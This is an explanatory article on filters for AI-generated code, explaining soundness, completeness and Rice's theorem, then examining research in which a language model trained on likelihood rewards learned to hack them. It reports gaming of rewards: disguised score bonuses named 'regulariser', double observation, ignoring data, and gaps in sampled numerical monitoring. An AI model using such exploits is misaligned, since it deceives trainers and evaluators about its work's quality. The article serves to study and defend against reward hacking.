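# Syntactic rules and semantic checks for filtering AI-generated programs and proofs

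## What a filter on AI outputs checks, and the two ways it errs

AI systems now write computer programs, statistical models and mathematical proofs faster than people can read them, so automatic filters often do the first screening of these outputs, and sometimes the only screening. A filter can check an output's form, or *syntax*, and reject anything outside a restricted language. It can also check what the output means or does, its *semantics*, by running it, calculating some quantity from it or proving something about it. For example, the syntax of "x+y" is three characters in a row, and its semantics is the sum of the numbers that x and y stand for.

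The AI system that writes the outputs is the *generator*. It produces many candidates, and the filter accepts or rejects each one. The verdict can serve as a training reward, a benchmark score or a condition for use. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model according to how much of a program's correctness proof an automatic verifier could complete. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether coding agents can keep building on their own earlier code, scores a step zero if the code fails to build or grading times out. The Linux operating system lets people load small programs, known as BPF programs, into its kernel, where a faulty one could crash the whole machine. eBPF Docs' *Verifier* describes the component that inspects each program before it is loaded.

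Wrongly accepting a kernel program exposes the machines that run it. Wrongly accepting an output during training does further harm, because the reward trains the generator to write more outputs like it.

That feedback is the source of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the measured objective without doing what its designers wanted it to measure. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, trained a small language model to write statistical models as code and rewarded it for the likelihood that each program reported. In both training runs, the model found ways to inflate this number within the first few steps, by writing programs whose likelihoods do not add up to one over all possible data. The constructs it used have legitimate uses for a trusted modeller. A model can learn such exploits without being asked to or intending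 to cheat, because training reinforces any bad output that happens to score well. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, list 54 kinds of exploit in coding, from editing the tests to manipulating timeouts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) adds that defects in the checking program are also loopholes. A filter's designer therefore has to treat outputs as possibly adversarial even when no one intends harm. *Multi-step SWE* takes this precaution by running the agent's code under a user account without special privileges.

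### Two ways to check that a program halts

A filter needs a precise *property* to guarantee, such as "the program halts on every input". A *syntactic rule* for this property could forbid unbounded loops, allowing only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. It would also forbid recursion (functions that call themselves), since recursion can repeat forever too. A *semantic check* could run the program on some input and wait, say, ten seconds for it to halt.

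Every program that obeys the rule halts, because it has finitely many instructions and repeats each of them finitely often. But the rule also rejects many programs that halt. A lecture at Hanyang University gives the example of a program that reads an integer x and, while x is greater than zero, subtracts one from it. If x starts at zero or below, the loop never begins. If x starts above zero, it falls by one each time until it reaches zero. The program halts on every integer, yet the rule rejects it because a "while" loop does not fix the number of repetitions in advance. Here the programmer can write "repeat x times" instead and pass, but some programs that always halt cannot be rewritten with counted loops. A textbook example is a program that computes the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any function that counted loops can compute.

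Linux enforced an even stricter rule for years. Before version 5.3, the kernel's verifier rejected any BPF program that contained a loop (eBPF Docs). Programmers usually worked around this by having the compiler copy out the loop body once per repetition, which made programs longer and did not always work. Later versions accept a loop if the verifier can follow it to its end, one iteration at a time, within a million instructions. Some programs that plainly halt are still rejected, because even a modest loop bound can reach that limit when loops are nested, according to Zingerman (2026) in *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*.

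If the program finishes on input 5 within ten seconds, then it halts on input 5 (assuming that it behaves the same way each time), but we can't conclude that it halts on input 6. If it is still running after ten seconds, it may run forever or it may need eleven. Running it for longer does not always settle the question. One example is a program that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and stops on reaching 1. From 5 it passes through 16, 8, 4 and 2. It has stopped from every start anyone has tried. The Collatz conjecture is that it always stops, and this remains open, according to ProofAtlas.

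The time limit does determine exactly whether a different property holds, that the program halts on this input within ten seconds. Many practical filters similarly replace the property their designers wanted with a nearby one that a machine can decide. This can be harmless, for example when the program's users enforce the same time limit, because a program that would have run forever is then cut off.

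### Sound, complete and the four possible verdicts

A check is *sound* if it never accepts an output that violates the property, and *complete* if it accepts every output that satisfies it. Meyer, in *Soundness and Completeness*, puts the same definitions as rejecting all violations and accepting all desirable cases. Either kind of failure has its own cell in the table of verdicts:

| | Filter accepts | Filter rejects |
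|---|---|---|
| Output satisfies the property | Correct acceptance | **False positive**: the countdown loop, under a ban on unbounded loops |
| Output violates the property | **False negative**: a program that halts on the tested input and loops forever on another | Correct rejection |

A check is sound if it has no false negatives and complete if it has no false positives. Either property is easy to achieve alone since, as Meyer points out, a check can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. Meyer thinks soundness is more important because a missed error usually does more harm than a false alarm, but also reports a "golden rule" among tool builders that false alarms make an analyser useless, because users stop reading its warnings. The share of false alarms among a filter's rejections depends on both the check and how common bad outputs are.

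In the literature, all of these words can also appear with the opposite meaning. Smaragdakis (2016) observes that "sound" typically means catching all bugs when it describes a static analysis, which reads code without running it, but warning only of true bugs when it describes a dynamic analysis, which runs the code. A security lecture at POSTECH (2026) defines a bug-finder as sound when every bug it reports is real. Patrice Godefroid's 2005 position paper, which Reid (2020) reviews in *The soundness of bugs is what matters (position statement)*, applies the word to the bugs themselves, so that a "sound" bug is one that can actually occur. Work on training rewards likewise often uses "false positive" to mean a bad solution that the checker passes, which is evidently the sense of "verifier false positives" in the subtitle of *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026).

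Meyer traces the confusion to authors not stating which cases they count as desirable. Suppose an analyser looks for dead code, code that can never run, and wrongly marks some live code as dead. In a style checker this is a false alarm, so the analyser is incomplete. In a compiler that deletes whatever the analyser marks, the same mistake removes code the program needs, so the analyser is unsound. In what follows, the desirable cases are outputs that satisfy the property, a "positive" is an output that the filter flags, and soundness is a guarantee about the outputs that the filter accepts.

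### Rice's theorem

A check that always terminates can be both sound and complete for a behavioural property of general programs only if the property is *trivial*, meaning that every program has it or none does. Rice (1953) showed in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no general method can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program has it. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato restate this result for checkers in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*.

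No checker can always tell whether a program halts. If one could, we could write a program that runs the checker on its own text, then loops forever if the answer is "halts" and stops if the answer is "does not halt". The checker would be wrong about this program whichever answer it gave. It follows that no checker can always tell whether a program returns the square of its input. Given any program A and any input i, we can write a new program that runs A on i, throws the result away, and then returns the square of its own input. The new program computes squares exactly when A halts on i, so a squaring checker could be used to tell whether A halts on i, which is impossible in general. Much the same construction works for any other non-trivial property of what programs compute.

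It matters that the check always terminates. A procedure that runs a program on one input and waits without limit will eventually confirm that the program halts if it does, and will never confirm this wrongly. But if the program loops forever, the procedure never returns a verdict.

Automatic verification still works for many programs, although people sometimes read the theorem as ruling it out. Rice remarked that "there will exist special methods for particular functions", and Meyer notes that current tools prove termination for very large classes of programs, especially when the programmer supplies a quantity that shrinks on every pass through a loop, as x does in the countdown.

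A restricted language can still guarantee a property despite the theorem. If a language has no unbounded loops and no recursion, all its programs halt, so the filter only has to check from the text that an output belongs to the language. But the restriction settles only the property it guarantees. Rice showed that other properties can remain undecidable even for *primitive recursive* functions, roughly those that counted loops can compute. Every such program halts on every input, but no general method can tell whether it ever outputs the number 7.

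Bounding a program's inputs and running time can make a property decidable. Cousot and colleagues use the example "this program, on input 0, finishes in n steps or fewer", which can be decided by running the program for up to n steps. The same method works for any finite list of inputs. Rice's theorem does not apply to this property, because two programs that compute the same function may take different numbers of steps. A check that tries every case within the bounds is sound and complete for the bounded property, but it may be impractical, since two 64-bit inputs give about 3.4 × 10³⁸ cases.

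### From text search to proof

The halting example may give the false impression that syntactic rules are sound but crude, and that semantic checks are accurate but let some bad outputs through.

The simplest syntactic rule is a text search that rejects any program containing the word "while". It is unsound because it accepts endless recursion, as well as a program that joins "wh" to "ile" and executes the result. It is also incomplete because it rejects the harmless countdown and any program that has the word in a comment. According to Dagstuhl's *Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering*, many companies rely on shallow syntactic analyses that leave their systems open to serious flaws. Showing that the ban on unbounded loops and recursion is sound takes an argument that covers every program it admits. Karwowski and colleagues give such an argument for a restricted modelling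 language, proving that no program in it can inflate its likelihood in the way described above. Even a proved rule protects only the language that the proof describes, and Smaragdakis warns that analyses that are sound for a simplified language are typically unsound for the full one.

A test suite is semantic, since it observes real behaviour, but it is unsound because a program can pass every test and still be wrong on inputs the tests leave out. Ma and colleagues give this as their reason for rewarding proofs instead. Møller and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Static Program Analysis*, repeat the maxim that testing may reveal errors but cannot show their absence. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) notes that tests used as rewards for software agents also check only the final state of the code, whatever shortcuts the agent took to get there. Tests can be incomplete too. For example, a test that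 requires the exact wording of an error message will reject good programs that word it differently.

*Static analysis* falls between reading a program's text and running it. It examines meaning by working out what the program could do if it ran. The Linux verifier, for example, tracks the range of values that each register, a small storage slot in the processor, might hold. If a register holds something between 10 and 30 and the program branches on whether the value exceeds 20, the verifier follows one branch with the range 10 to 20 and the other with 21 to 30.

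The table below orders the main checks by how far they go into an output's meaning, again with halting as the property.

| Check | What it examines | What acceptance establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | Characters | The banned word is absent |
| Rule on structure or types | The parsed program | The program belongs to the restricted language, and halts if someone has proved that all programs there do |
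| Static analysis | Possible values along every path | The program halts, if the approximation covers every real run |
| Tests with a time limit | Actual runs on chosen inputs | The program halts on those inputs |
| Exhaustive bounded check | Every case within fixed bounds | The program halts in all of those cases |
| Full proof | A formal argument about all inputs | The program halts on every input, if the proof checker works and the formal statement says what its author meant |

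Checks lower in the table are not always more reliable. Tests check more of a program's meaning than a structural rule does, but they guarantee less than a rule backed by a proof.

A language model that judges a program's or proof's behaviour only by reading it doesn't fit neatly into any row here. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) tested how reliable such judgments are. A judge model predicted whether a newly written test would block a known exploit, meaning a wrong patch that the existing tests accept. It answered yes in 61 cases that could be checked by running the test, and it was wrong in 30 of them.

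## Likelihood hacking and the numerical test for it

A *probabilistic program* is a statistical model written as code. Staton (2025) defines probabilistic programming this way in *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning* and gives models of Covid-19 and the Large Hadron Collider as examples. In a language such as Stan, or PyMC (a Python library), the modeller describes how the data could have been generated, and a separate inference engine does the calculations.

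### Sampling, observing and scoring

Suppose a program models three flips of a coin with unknown bias. It *samples* the probability of heads, p, from a prior distribution, here uniform between 0 and 1. It then *observes* the flips, multiplying the run's weight by the probability of each flip given p. If the program draws p = 0.7 and the data are heads, heads, tails, the weight is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147. The software stores the logarithm of this weight, called the *score*, so observing a flip adds its log-probability to the score.

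Most of these languages also have a construct that adds an arbitrary amount to the score, such as Potential in PyMC and "target +=" in Stan. Modellers use it to encode custom priors or expert knowledge. Karwowski and colleagues found similar constructs in Pyro, WebPPL, Turing and several other languages.

Nobody observes p, so it is a *latent* variable. To evaluate the model on the data alone, the engine averages the weight over all values of p the prior allows. This average is the *marginal likelihood*, written Z(y) for data y. With a uniform prior, Z(y) is 1/4 for three heads, 1/4 for three tails, and 1/12 for each of the six mixed sequences.

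A high Z(y) means that the model gave the data a high probability, which seems a sensible thing to reward. If Z is a proper probability distribution, and the data come from some true distribution h, then

average of log Z(y) = constant − KL(h ‖ Z).

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one and is zero only if they match. So on average, no honest program can score higher than one with the true distribution.

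Some systems use language models to write probabilistic programs but don't train the models on the resulting scores. *RefineStat* (2025), for example, describes a search in which a small, unmodified language model rewrites the prior or the likelihood to improve a program's diagnostics. Karwowski and colleagues did train their model on log Z(y), which gave it an incentive to break the condition that Z is a proper distribution.

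### Total mass

Probabilities over all possible data must add up to one. The *total mass* M of a program is what its likelihoods actually add up to:

M = Σ Z(y) for discrete data, or M = ∫ Z(y) dy for continuous data.

For the honest coin model, M = 1/4 + 1/4 + 6 × 1/12 = 1. Karwowski and colleagues call a program *likelihood hacking* if M differs from 1 for at least one setting of its input parameters. Input parameters are quantities the program takes as given, such as the predictor x in a regression of y on x. The program averages over latent variables like p, so they don't count as input parameters.

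If M is finite and positive, we can write Z(y) = M × q(y), where q is a proper distribution. The average reward then becomes

average of log Z(y) = log M + constant − KL(h ‖ q).

A program can therefore raise its score either by bringing q closer to the true distribution or by increasing M, and increasing M requires no knowledge of the data. Scoring the program on fresh data, the usual defence against overfitting, doesn't prevent this because log M is added to the score whatever the data are.

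The definition also covers programs with M below 1, which report lower scores than the proper model q would. This gives them no advantage, but it means their scores can't be compared with those of other programs. A model with M = 1 can still be a bad one. For example, a program that gives probability one to "heads, heads, heads" and zero to everything else has M = 1 but models most coins very badly.

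The simplest hack adds a constant to the score. One PyMC program from the training runs had a Potential equal to −log(10⁻⁴) − log(1 − 10⁻⁴), which is about 9.21 *nats* (natural-logarithm units, where adding one nat multiplies a likelihood by e ≈ 2.718). Since e^9.21 is about 10,000, this bonus multiplies M, and Z(y) for every y, by about 10,000. The program's reward was +8.39. Without the bonus it would have been about −0.82, the logarithm of 0.44, which is a valid probability.

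Another hack is to ignore the data. A program that samples p and observes nothing keeps a weight of 1 whatever the flips were. The table compares these two hacks with the honest model, with the constant bonus applied to the uniform coin.

| Heads in three flips | Number of sequences | Z(y), honest model | Z(y), 9.21-nat bonus | Z(y), no observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | about 2,500 | 1 |
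| 1 | 3 | 1/12 | about 833 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/12 | about 833 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 | about 2,500 | 1 |
| **Total mass M** | 8 | **1** | **about 10,000** | **8** |

The program that observes nothing always scores log 1 = 0, while the legitimate uniform model averages −1.94 when every bias is equally likely. A program that Karwowski and colleagues found during training has much the same effect as the one that observes nothing, but less obviously. It computes the coin's bias from the flips, so in exact arithmetic each flip gets probability one, and M is again 8.

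A score term s can also depend on latent variables. If it depends only on them and the rest of the program is honest, M is the average of e^s over the prior. One of the paper's example programs samples a slope β from a standard normal distribution and adds log(1 + e^(−10(|β| − 5))) to the score. This adds about 40 nats at β = 1 and almost nothing beyond |β| = 6. Averaging over the prior gives M ≈ 4 × 10²⁰, although the term doesn't measure how well the model fits y.

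### Observing the same datum twice

An arbitrary bonus is suspicious on sight, but observing a datum twice could easily be a coding mistake, and its effect on M can go either way. Suppose a program observes a number y under a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and then observes it again under the same distribution. The second observation squares the density:

[1/(σ√(2π)) × e^(−(y−μ)²/(2σ²))]² = 1/(2πσ²) × e^(−(y−μ)²/σ²).

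The exponential on the right integrates to σ√π, so

M = σ√π / (2πσ²) = 1/(2σ√π).

M doesn't depend on the mean, so μ can be fixed or depend on a latent variable. At σ = 1, M is 0.28, and the program under-reports its likelihood. At σ = 0.1, M is 2.8. At σ = 1/(2√π), which is about 0.282, M is exactly 1 and the program isn't likelihood hacking, even though it uses the datum twice. A rule against double observation would therefore reject a program that an accurate test of M would accept.

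The paper's example of double-counting lowers M because it has σ = 1. A generator would get more reward with a small σ. Changing the units also changes M. If σ is 0.1 metres, M is 2.8, but the same program with its data in centimetres has σ = 10 and M = 0.028. If the program samples σ from a prior that allows values arbitrarily close to zero, such as a half-normal distribution, M is infinite because the average of 1/σ diverges.

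Observing each coin flip twice under the same p gives a mass of p² + (1 − p)² per flip. This is below 1 unless p is exactly 0 or 1, so double observation normally lowers the reward. One high-scoring program from the training runs observed its flips twice, once as coin flips and once under a Beta(1,1) distribution, which is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. Its density is 1 at both 0 and 1, so the extra observation had no effect. The program's reward came from a score term, −10 log(p + 10⁻⁶), which adds about 7 nats at p = 0.5 and 69 nats at p = 0.001.

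### Enumerating all eight sequences

With only three binary data points, Karwowski and colleagues could test M almost directly from its definition:

1. List the 2³ = 8 possible sequences of flips.
2. Run the program on each sequence and estimate log Z(y) by *sequential Monte Carlo* with 500 particles.
3. Exponentiate the eight estimates, add them up and take the logarithm, which gives an estimate of log M.
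4. Flag the program if this estimate is above 0.05 or below −0.05, meaning that M is above about 1.051 or below about 0.951.

In step 2, the particles are 500 guesses at the latent variables, drawn from the prior. The algorithm introduces the likelihood in stages. At each stage it weights the particles by how well they fit the data, records the average weight, replaces lighter particles with copies of heavier ones, and moves the copies slightly. The product of the average weights estimates Z(y).

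The test should give a log M near 0 for a program that doesn't hack the likelihood, 9.21 for the program that adds a constant bonus, and log 8 ≈ 2.08 for the program that observes nothing.

For discrete data, a positive log Z(y) is a warning sign that takes less computation to check. No outcome can have a probability above one, so a normalised program can't have a positive log Z(y), apart from estimation error. A reward of +7 implies a Z(y) of about 1,100 for one sequence, so M must be at least that large. But a hacked program's reward can easily stay below zero. One program in the training runs added log(d + 1) to its score, where d is the number of flips. With three flips, this adds log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats, so M = 4, yet the program's reward was −0.51. That reward looks normal on its own, and the hack shows only when Z(y) is summed over all eight sequences. With continuous data, a positive log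 Z(y) is not a warning sign, because a normalised density can exceed one. For example, a Gaussian with σ = 0.01 has a density of about 40 at its centre.

Adding up the score terms at a single draw of the latent variables from the fitted model is an unreliable way to measure the bonus they contribute. This method correctly gives 9.21 for the constant bonus, but it gave roughly zero for two of the catalogued hacks, which had earned rewards of +10.43 and +9.83.

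One of these two added log a − log b to the score, where a and b were latent probabilities from independent parts of the model. Suppose, for simplicity, that a and b are each equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. They are equal in half of all draws from the prior, and the bonus is then exactly zero. Averaging the bonus over more draws wouldn't help, because log a − log b also averages zero. But M depends on the average of the ratio a/b, which takes the values 1, 1, 9 and 1/9 with equal probability, so M ≈ 2.8. The marginal likelihood averages weights, not their logarithms, so a few heavily weighted values of the latent variables can dominate it. Sequential Monte Carlo detects this effect because it estimates the full average.

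### Integrating over continuous data

Continuous data can't be listed, so the sum becomes an integral. Karwowski and colleagues built this version for a regression task in Stan, in which programs predict y from a single predictor x using one latent slope, β. Each program got eight training points and eight held-out points, and its reward was the average over the held-out points of

log Z(training data and the new point) − log Z(training data).

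This is the log-density that the model gives to a new point after learning from the training data. Taking the held-out points one at a time keeps the calculation manageable. Integrating over eight values of y jointly would be an eight-dimensional problem, but this way there are eight separate one-dimensional ones. For each held-out x that it audited, the checker computed

M = ∫ Z(training data and (x, y)) / Z(training data) dy

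by *quadrature*, which replaces an integral with a weighted sum of the function's values at chosen points. An inner quadrature averaged over β at equally spaced values within fixed bounds. An outer one integrated over y by the Gauss–Hermite method, whose points suit functions that fall away like a bell curve.

One program from these runs added the sum of squared residuals to the score, so its likelihood grew without limit as y moved away from the prediction. Its M is infinite, but quadrature still returns a finite number because it is a weighted sum over finitely many points. The researchers therefore added tail diagnostics to flag programs whose predictive density did not decay at large |y|, since the quadrature results for those programs could not be trusted. They report that this happened very rarely.

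A program with infinite mass can look harmless. One PyMC program from a related regression experiment sampled the noise level σ from a half-Cauchy distribution, a common prior, and added log σ − 1 to the score, with a comment about improving "identifiability". By the rule for latent-dependent terms, M is the average of σ divided by e. A half-Cauchy distribution has an infinite average, so M is infinite, though Z(y) is finite for any ordinary dataset.

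The test also depends on how the software reports densities. Stan drops constant factors by default because they don't affect ordinary inference. For a standard normal distribution the dropped factor is 1/√(2π), and without it a program that doesn't hack the likelihood would appear to have M ≈ 2.5, so the researchers had to switch this default off.

The regression test checks a slightly different property from the one that defines likelihood hacking. A constant bonus multiplies Z by the same factor for the training data and the enlarged data, so it cancels in the ratio. A program with a constant bonus of 9.21 nats would therefore pass, even though its likelihood over complete datasets has a mass of 10,000. Missing this bonus does no harm in this set-up, because the bonus also cancels from the reward.

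### What a small model wrote when rewarded for likelihood

Karwowski and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open language model with four billion parameters, to write PyMC models of three coin flips. For each prompt, they drew the coin's bias uniformly at random and flipped the coin three times. At each training step, the model wrote 160 programs for each of five prompts, 800 in total, and the reward was log Z(y) on the prompt's flips. The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), reinforces programs that score above their group's average. Programs that failed to run got a failure reward, and the researchers capped rewards at +20 to keep training stable.

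| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed training steps | 29 | 28 |
| Programs written | 23,053 | 22,257 |
| Valid programs | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Valid programs with a Potential | 804 (4.6%) | 606 (3.6%) |
| Programs with a reward above 0 | 64 | 42 |
| Programs at the +20 cap | 5 | 12 |
| Highest failure rate in one normalisation check | 12.5% | 20.0% |

Every five steps, the researchers ran the eight-sequence test on a few programs. By step 5 it had flagged one program out of eight in each run. The outlying rewards, between +7 and +20, are impossible for a normalised model of coin flips. Every program with a reward above +3 contained an arbitrary score term, often with a name like "regulariser", "smoothness" or "bias_prior". The same formula appeared independently in three programs across the two runs.

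Karwowski and colleagues conclude that training drove violation rates "well above the untrained-model baseline". The baseline is 0.79%, or 11 flagged programs among 1,400 that seven untrained models wrote. The comparison is loose, partly because the seven models did not include the one in the experiment. A heuristic classifier found the baseline exploits, while the two runs' rates of 4.6% and 3.6% are based on counts of Potentials, which are not always hacks. The baseline is also a share of all programs, including ones that didn't compile. Four of the 11 flagged programs came from Mistral 7B, which produced valid code only 6% of the time. As shares of all programs, the two runs' rates are 3.5% and 2.7%. These are still several times the baseline, but measuring the same model before and after training would be more convincing.

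There is strong evidence that the model finds such programs quickly. The catalogue of exploits includes a disguised regulariser worth +7.62 from step 0, presumably before training had changed the model. So the model could probably already write these exploits, and generating 800 programs per step was enough to produce some. GRPO can then reinforce them strongly, because it measures each reward in standard deviations from the group's average. If 159 programs in a group of 160 earn the same reward and one earns more, that one is 12.6 standard deviations above the average.

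There is much less evidence that hacking became the dominant behaviour. Fewer than 0.4% of valid programs in either run received a positive reward, and the totals don't show whether the share of hacks was still rising when the runs stopped. In a larger audit of six unfiltered runs of the three-flip task, 11 of 961 sampled programs (1.1%) were not normalised.

The Stan regression runs, which trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, for 200 steps, similarly produced repeated hacks. One program added squared residuals to its score and earned 1,841.57, against an average reward of −2.86, by fitting the data as badly as possible. Versions of this hack appeared in batches 10, 28 and 88. Another program multiplied its log-density, which was negative, by a large negative constant.

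Yet the model never settled on any of these hacks. The share of groups containing a hack rose slightly over training, but the 95% confidence interval for the slope includes zero. Meanwhile, the model's outputs became less varied and converged on a few correct models with ordinary scores, until only about 5% of the programs in a batch were distinct. Karwowski and colleagues write that they were "unable to get the fine-tuning process to properly internalise" the hacks. They tried clipping the rewards, but not replay buffers (which would show the model its rare successes again) or a penalty for losing variety. The result doesn't show that the model naturally resists hacking, because a model that writes the same few programs over and over will also miss legitimate improvements.

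The regression hacks were also partly prompted. The researchers varied the instructions to get more diverse programs, and one version offered a "compact high-score pattern" that scored y twice through "target +=", with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The same kind of calculation as before gives M ≈ 0.36 per data point for this example, so copying it would not improve the score. This is consistent with the researchers' statement that they kept high-scoring hacks out of the examples, but the example still showed the model which construct to use.

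### Limits of the numerical test

The eight-sequence test is feasible because it needs only eight runs of sequential Monte Carlo, one for each sequence. With d binary data points there are 2^d sequences, which is about a million for 20 points and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for 100. Testing only a sample of the sequences would take less computation, but a program can concentrate its excess mass on a few that the sample misses. The regression version avoids this growth by taking held-out points one at a time, but it checks a different mass.

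Even when the test includes every sequence, each Z(y) is only an estimate. For the honest uniform coin, if the eight estimates of log Z(y) have independent errors with a standard deviation of s, the estimate of log M has an error of about 0.41s. To keep two standard deviations within the tolerance of 0.05, s has to be below about 0.06. Rare events are harder to handle. Suppose a program adds 20 nats in a region that holds one millionth of the prior. Its true mass is about 486, but 500 particles drawn from the prior have only a 0.05% chance of including one that starts in that region, so the test will usually fail to detect the hack. The reward comes from the same kind of estimate, so it will usually leave out the extra mass too, but an occasional run will sample the region and give the program an inflated reward.

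The test is designed to pass errors within its tolerance. A program with a constant bonus of 0.04 nats has M ≈ 1.04 and meets the definition of likelihood hacking, but the bonus is too small for the test to distinguish from noise. The gain is tiny next to +20, but it could still matter late in training because GRPO scales rewards by the spread within each group. When all the other programs in a group score almost the same, even a small bonus can be large after scaling.

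The definition also requires M = 1 for every setting of the inputs, but a numerical test checks only the settings someone tries. For example, a program that observes y twice, with σ as an input, passes at σ = 0.282 and fails almost everywhere else. Similarly, a bonus of log(d/3), where d is the number of flips, is zero for three flips and 2.3 nats for thirty.

Computation limits how many programs get tested, because the test needs eight estimates of Z(y) per program while the reward needs one. In the coin experiment, the researchers tested 5 to 10 programs every five steps, during which the model wrote about 4,000. Nearly all the programs went into training unchecked, so the test served to monitor the training run, and it wasn't very sensitive. If 4% of programs are hacks, eight checks find none of them 72% of the time (0.96⁸ ≈ 0.72), and at the 1.1% rate from the larger audit they find none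 91% of the time. A 95% chance of catching at least one takes 74 checks at the higher rate and about 260 at the lower one. The individual failure rates are just as imprecise. One failure in eight is 12.5%, but it is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 53%.

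## Syntactic rules that exclude unnormalised programs

The numerical test estimates M for one program at a time, and only at the input settings someone tries. Karwowski and colleagues also developed a syntactic rule that restricts the modelling language so that every program in it has M = 1. A filter then only has to read a program's code and confirm that it belongs to the language. This takes far less computation than eight runs of sequential Monte Carlo, so a trainer can check every program.

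The *safe language* is made by limiting or removing three features of a small idealised language that has sample, observe and score statements.

### The three restrictions

1. A program must use each data point exactly once, by observing it, and can't observe anything else.
2. A program can't add arbitrary terms to its score.
3. A program can't add two densities together and observe data under the sum.

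The first restriction blocks double observation and several other hacks. It excludes programs that leave data unused, whether they observe nothing or observe an invented constant in place of the data. It also excludes the program from the training runs that computed the coin's bias from the flips, because that program uses the flips in a calculation before observing them.

The second restriction excludes every score bonus from the training runs, whether it was constant or depended on a latent variable or the number of flips. It applies even to bonuses with names like "regulariser", because the rule covers the construct regardless of its purpose.

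The third restriction is needed because the sum of two probability densities integrates to 2. A program that observes n data points under such sums has M = 2ⁿ, which is about 1,000 for ten data points. Modellers do have good reasons to combine distributions, for example when the data come from two different populations. For this, the safe language keeps a proper mixture,

mix(t; D₁, D₂) = α × D₁ + (1 − α) × D₂, with α = 1/(1 + eᵗ).

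The weights add up to one, so the mixture does too. The program can supply any number t, but α always lies between 0 and 1, so a generator can't inflate M through its choice of t.

The table applies the restrictions to programs that model a single coin flip.

| What the program does | M | Restriction it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the flip under a fair coin | 1 | None |
| Observes the flip under a mixture of two coins | 1 | None |
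| Observes nothing | 2 | Single use |
| Sets the coin's bias equal to the flip, then observes the flip | 2 | Single use |
| Observes the flip twice under a fair coin | 1/2 | Single use |
| Observes the flip once and adds 3 nats to the score | about 20 | No free score terms |
| Observes the flip under the sum of two fair coins | 2 | No density addition |

The restrictions are conservative. For example, the first one rejects even the double observation with σ = 1/(2√π), which has M = 1.

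### How the types enforce single use

A *type system* is a set of rules that assigns a type, such as "number" or "true or false", to each part of a program. If no rule fits a part, the checker rejects the program. In the safe language, the types also record which data points each part uses up.

To do this, the type system keeps two lists of variables. The list Γ holds ordinary variables, such as latent variables and predictors, which a program can use as often as it likes. The list Δ holds the data points. The notation

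Γ; Δ ⊢ p : P(T)

means that program p, given the ordinary variables in Γ, uses up exactly the data points in Δ and returns a random result of type T. There is one rule for each kind of statement:

- **return(t)** and **sample(D)** use up no data, so Δ must be empty.
- **observe(x, D)** uses up x and nothing else. The distribution D can refer only to ordinary variables.
- **let v ← p₁ in p₂** runs p₁, stores its result as v, and then runs p₂. The rule splits Δ into two parts with no overlap, one for p₁ and one for p₂.
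- **if p₀ then p₁ else p₂** gives some data points to the condition p₀ and all the others to both branches, since only one branch runs.

A program that observes y twice has the form "let v ← observe(y, D) in observe(y, D)". Both halves need y, but the let rule can give it to only one of them, so the program has no valid type. A program that observes nothing also fails, because its Δ has to be empty and the trainer has fixed a Δ that contains y.

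Observing a data point returns its value as an ordinary variable. The program can use that value in any calculation but can't observe it again, because observe accepts only variables from Δ. This allows many common models. In one example from the paper, a regression whose predictor x is also data, the program observes x under a standard normal distribution and then observes y under a Gaussian centred on β times the observed x. A weather model could similarly centre each day's temperature on the previous day's. Reusing an observed value is harmless because the program has already assigned it a distribution.

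The rule for conditionals prevents two further hacks. In the first, a program tosses an internal coin and observes the data flip only if the toss comes up heads, so M = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 = 1.5. The rule excludes this program because its branches use different data. In the second, a program looks at the flip and then observes it under a coin certain to give that result, so M = 2. The rule still allows a program to choose at random between observing y under a narrow Gaussian and observing it under a wide one, because both branches use y once and the program is an ordinary mixture.

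### Why every safe program has M = 1

Karwowski and colleagues prove that if a program has a valid type in the safe language, then M = 1 for every setting of its input parameters. They use induction on the program's structure, showing that the result holds for the simplest programs and still holds when a let or an if combines programs for which it holds.

Programs of the form return(t) or sample(D) involve no data, and their total weight is 1. For observe(x, D), the likelihood Z(x) is the density of D at x. Z integrates to 1 over x because D is a proper distribution.

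In "let v ← p₁ in p₂", let x₁ stand for the data that p₁ uses and x₂ for the data that p₂ uses. Given x₁, the first program produces a weighted distribution μ over its possible results u. The second program's likelihood can depend on u, so write it as Z₂(x₂; u). The likelihood of the whole program averages over u:

Z(x₁, x₂) = ∫ Z₂(x₂; u) dμ(u).

To get M, we integrate this over all the data:

M = ∫ [ ∫ ( ∫ Z₂(x₂; u) dμ(u) ) dx₂ ] dx₁.

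The proof now swaps the two inner integrals, so that the integral over x₂ comes before the one over u:

M = ∫ [ ∫ ( ∫ Z₂(x₂; u) dx₂ ) dμ(u) ] dx₁.

The innermost integral is now the total mass of p₂ for a fixed u, which is 1 for every u by the induction hypothesis. This leaves the total weight of μ inside the square brackets, which is Z₁(x₁), the likelihood of the first program. So M = ∫ Z₁(x₁) dx₁, which is also 1 by the induction hypothesis for p₁.

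Tonelli's theorem permits the swap because likelihoods are never negative. The weights in μ may add up to infinity for some data, so the researchers use a version of the theorem that covers such cases. For a single coin flip y with a uniform prior on the bias p, the swap looks like this:

M = Σ ∫ P(y | p) dp = ∫ [ P(heads | p) + P(tails | p) ] dp = ∫ 1 dp = 1.

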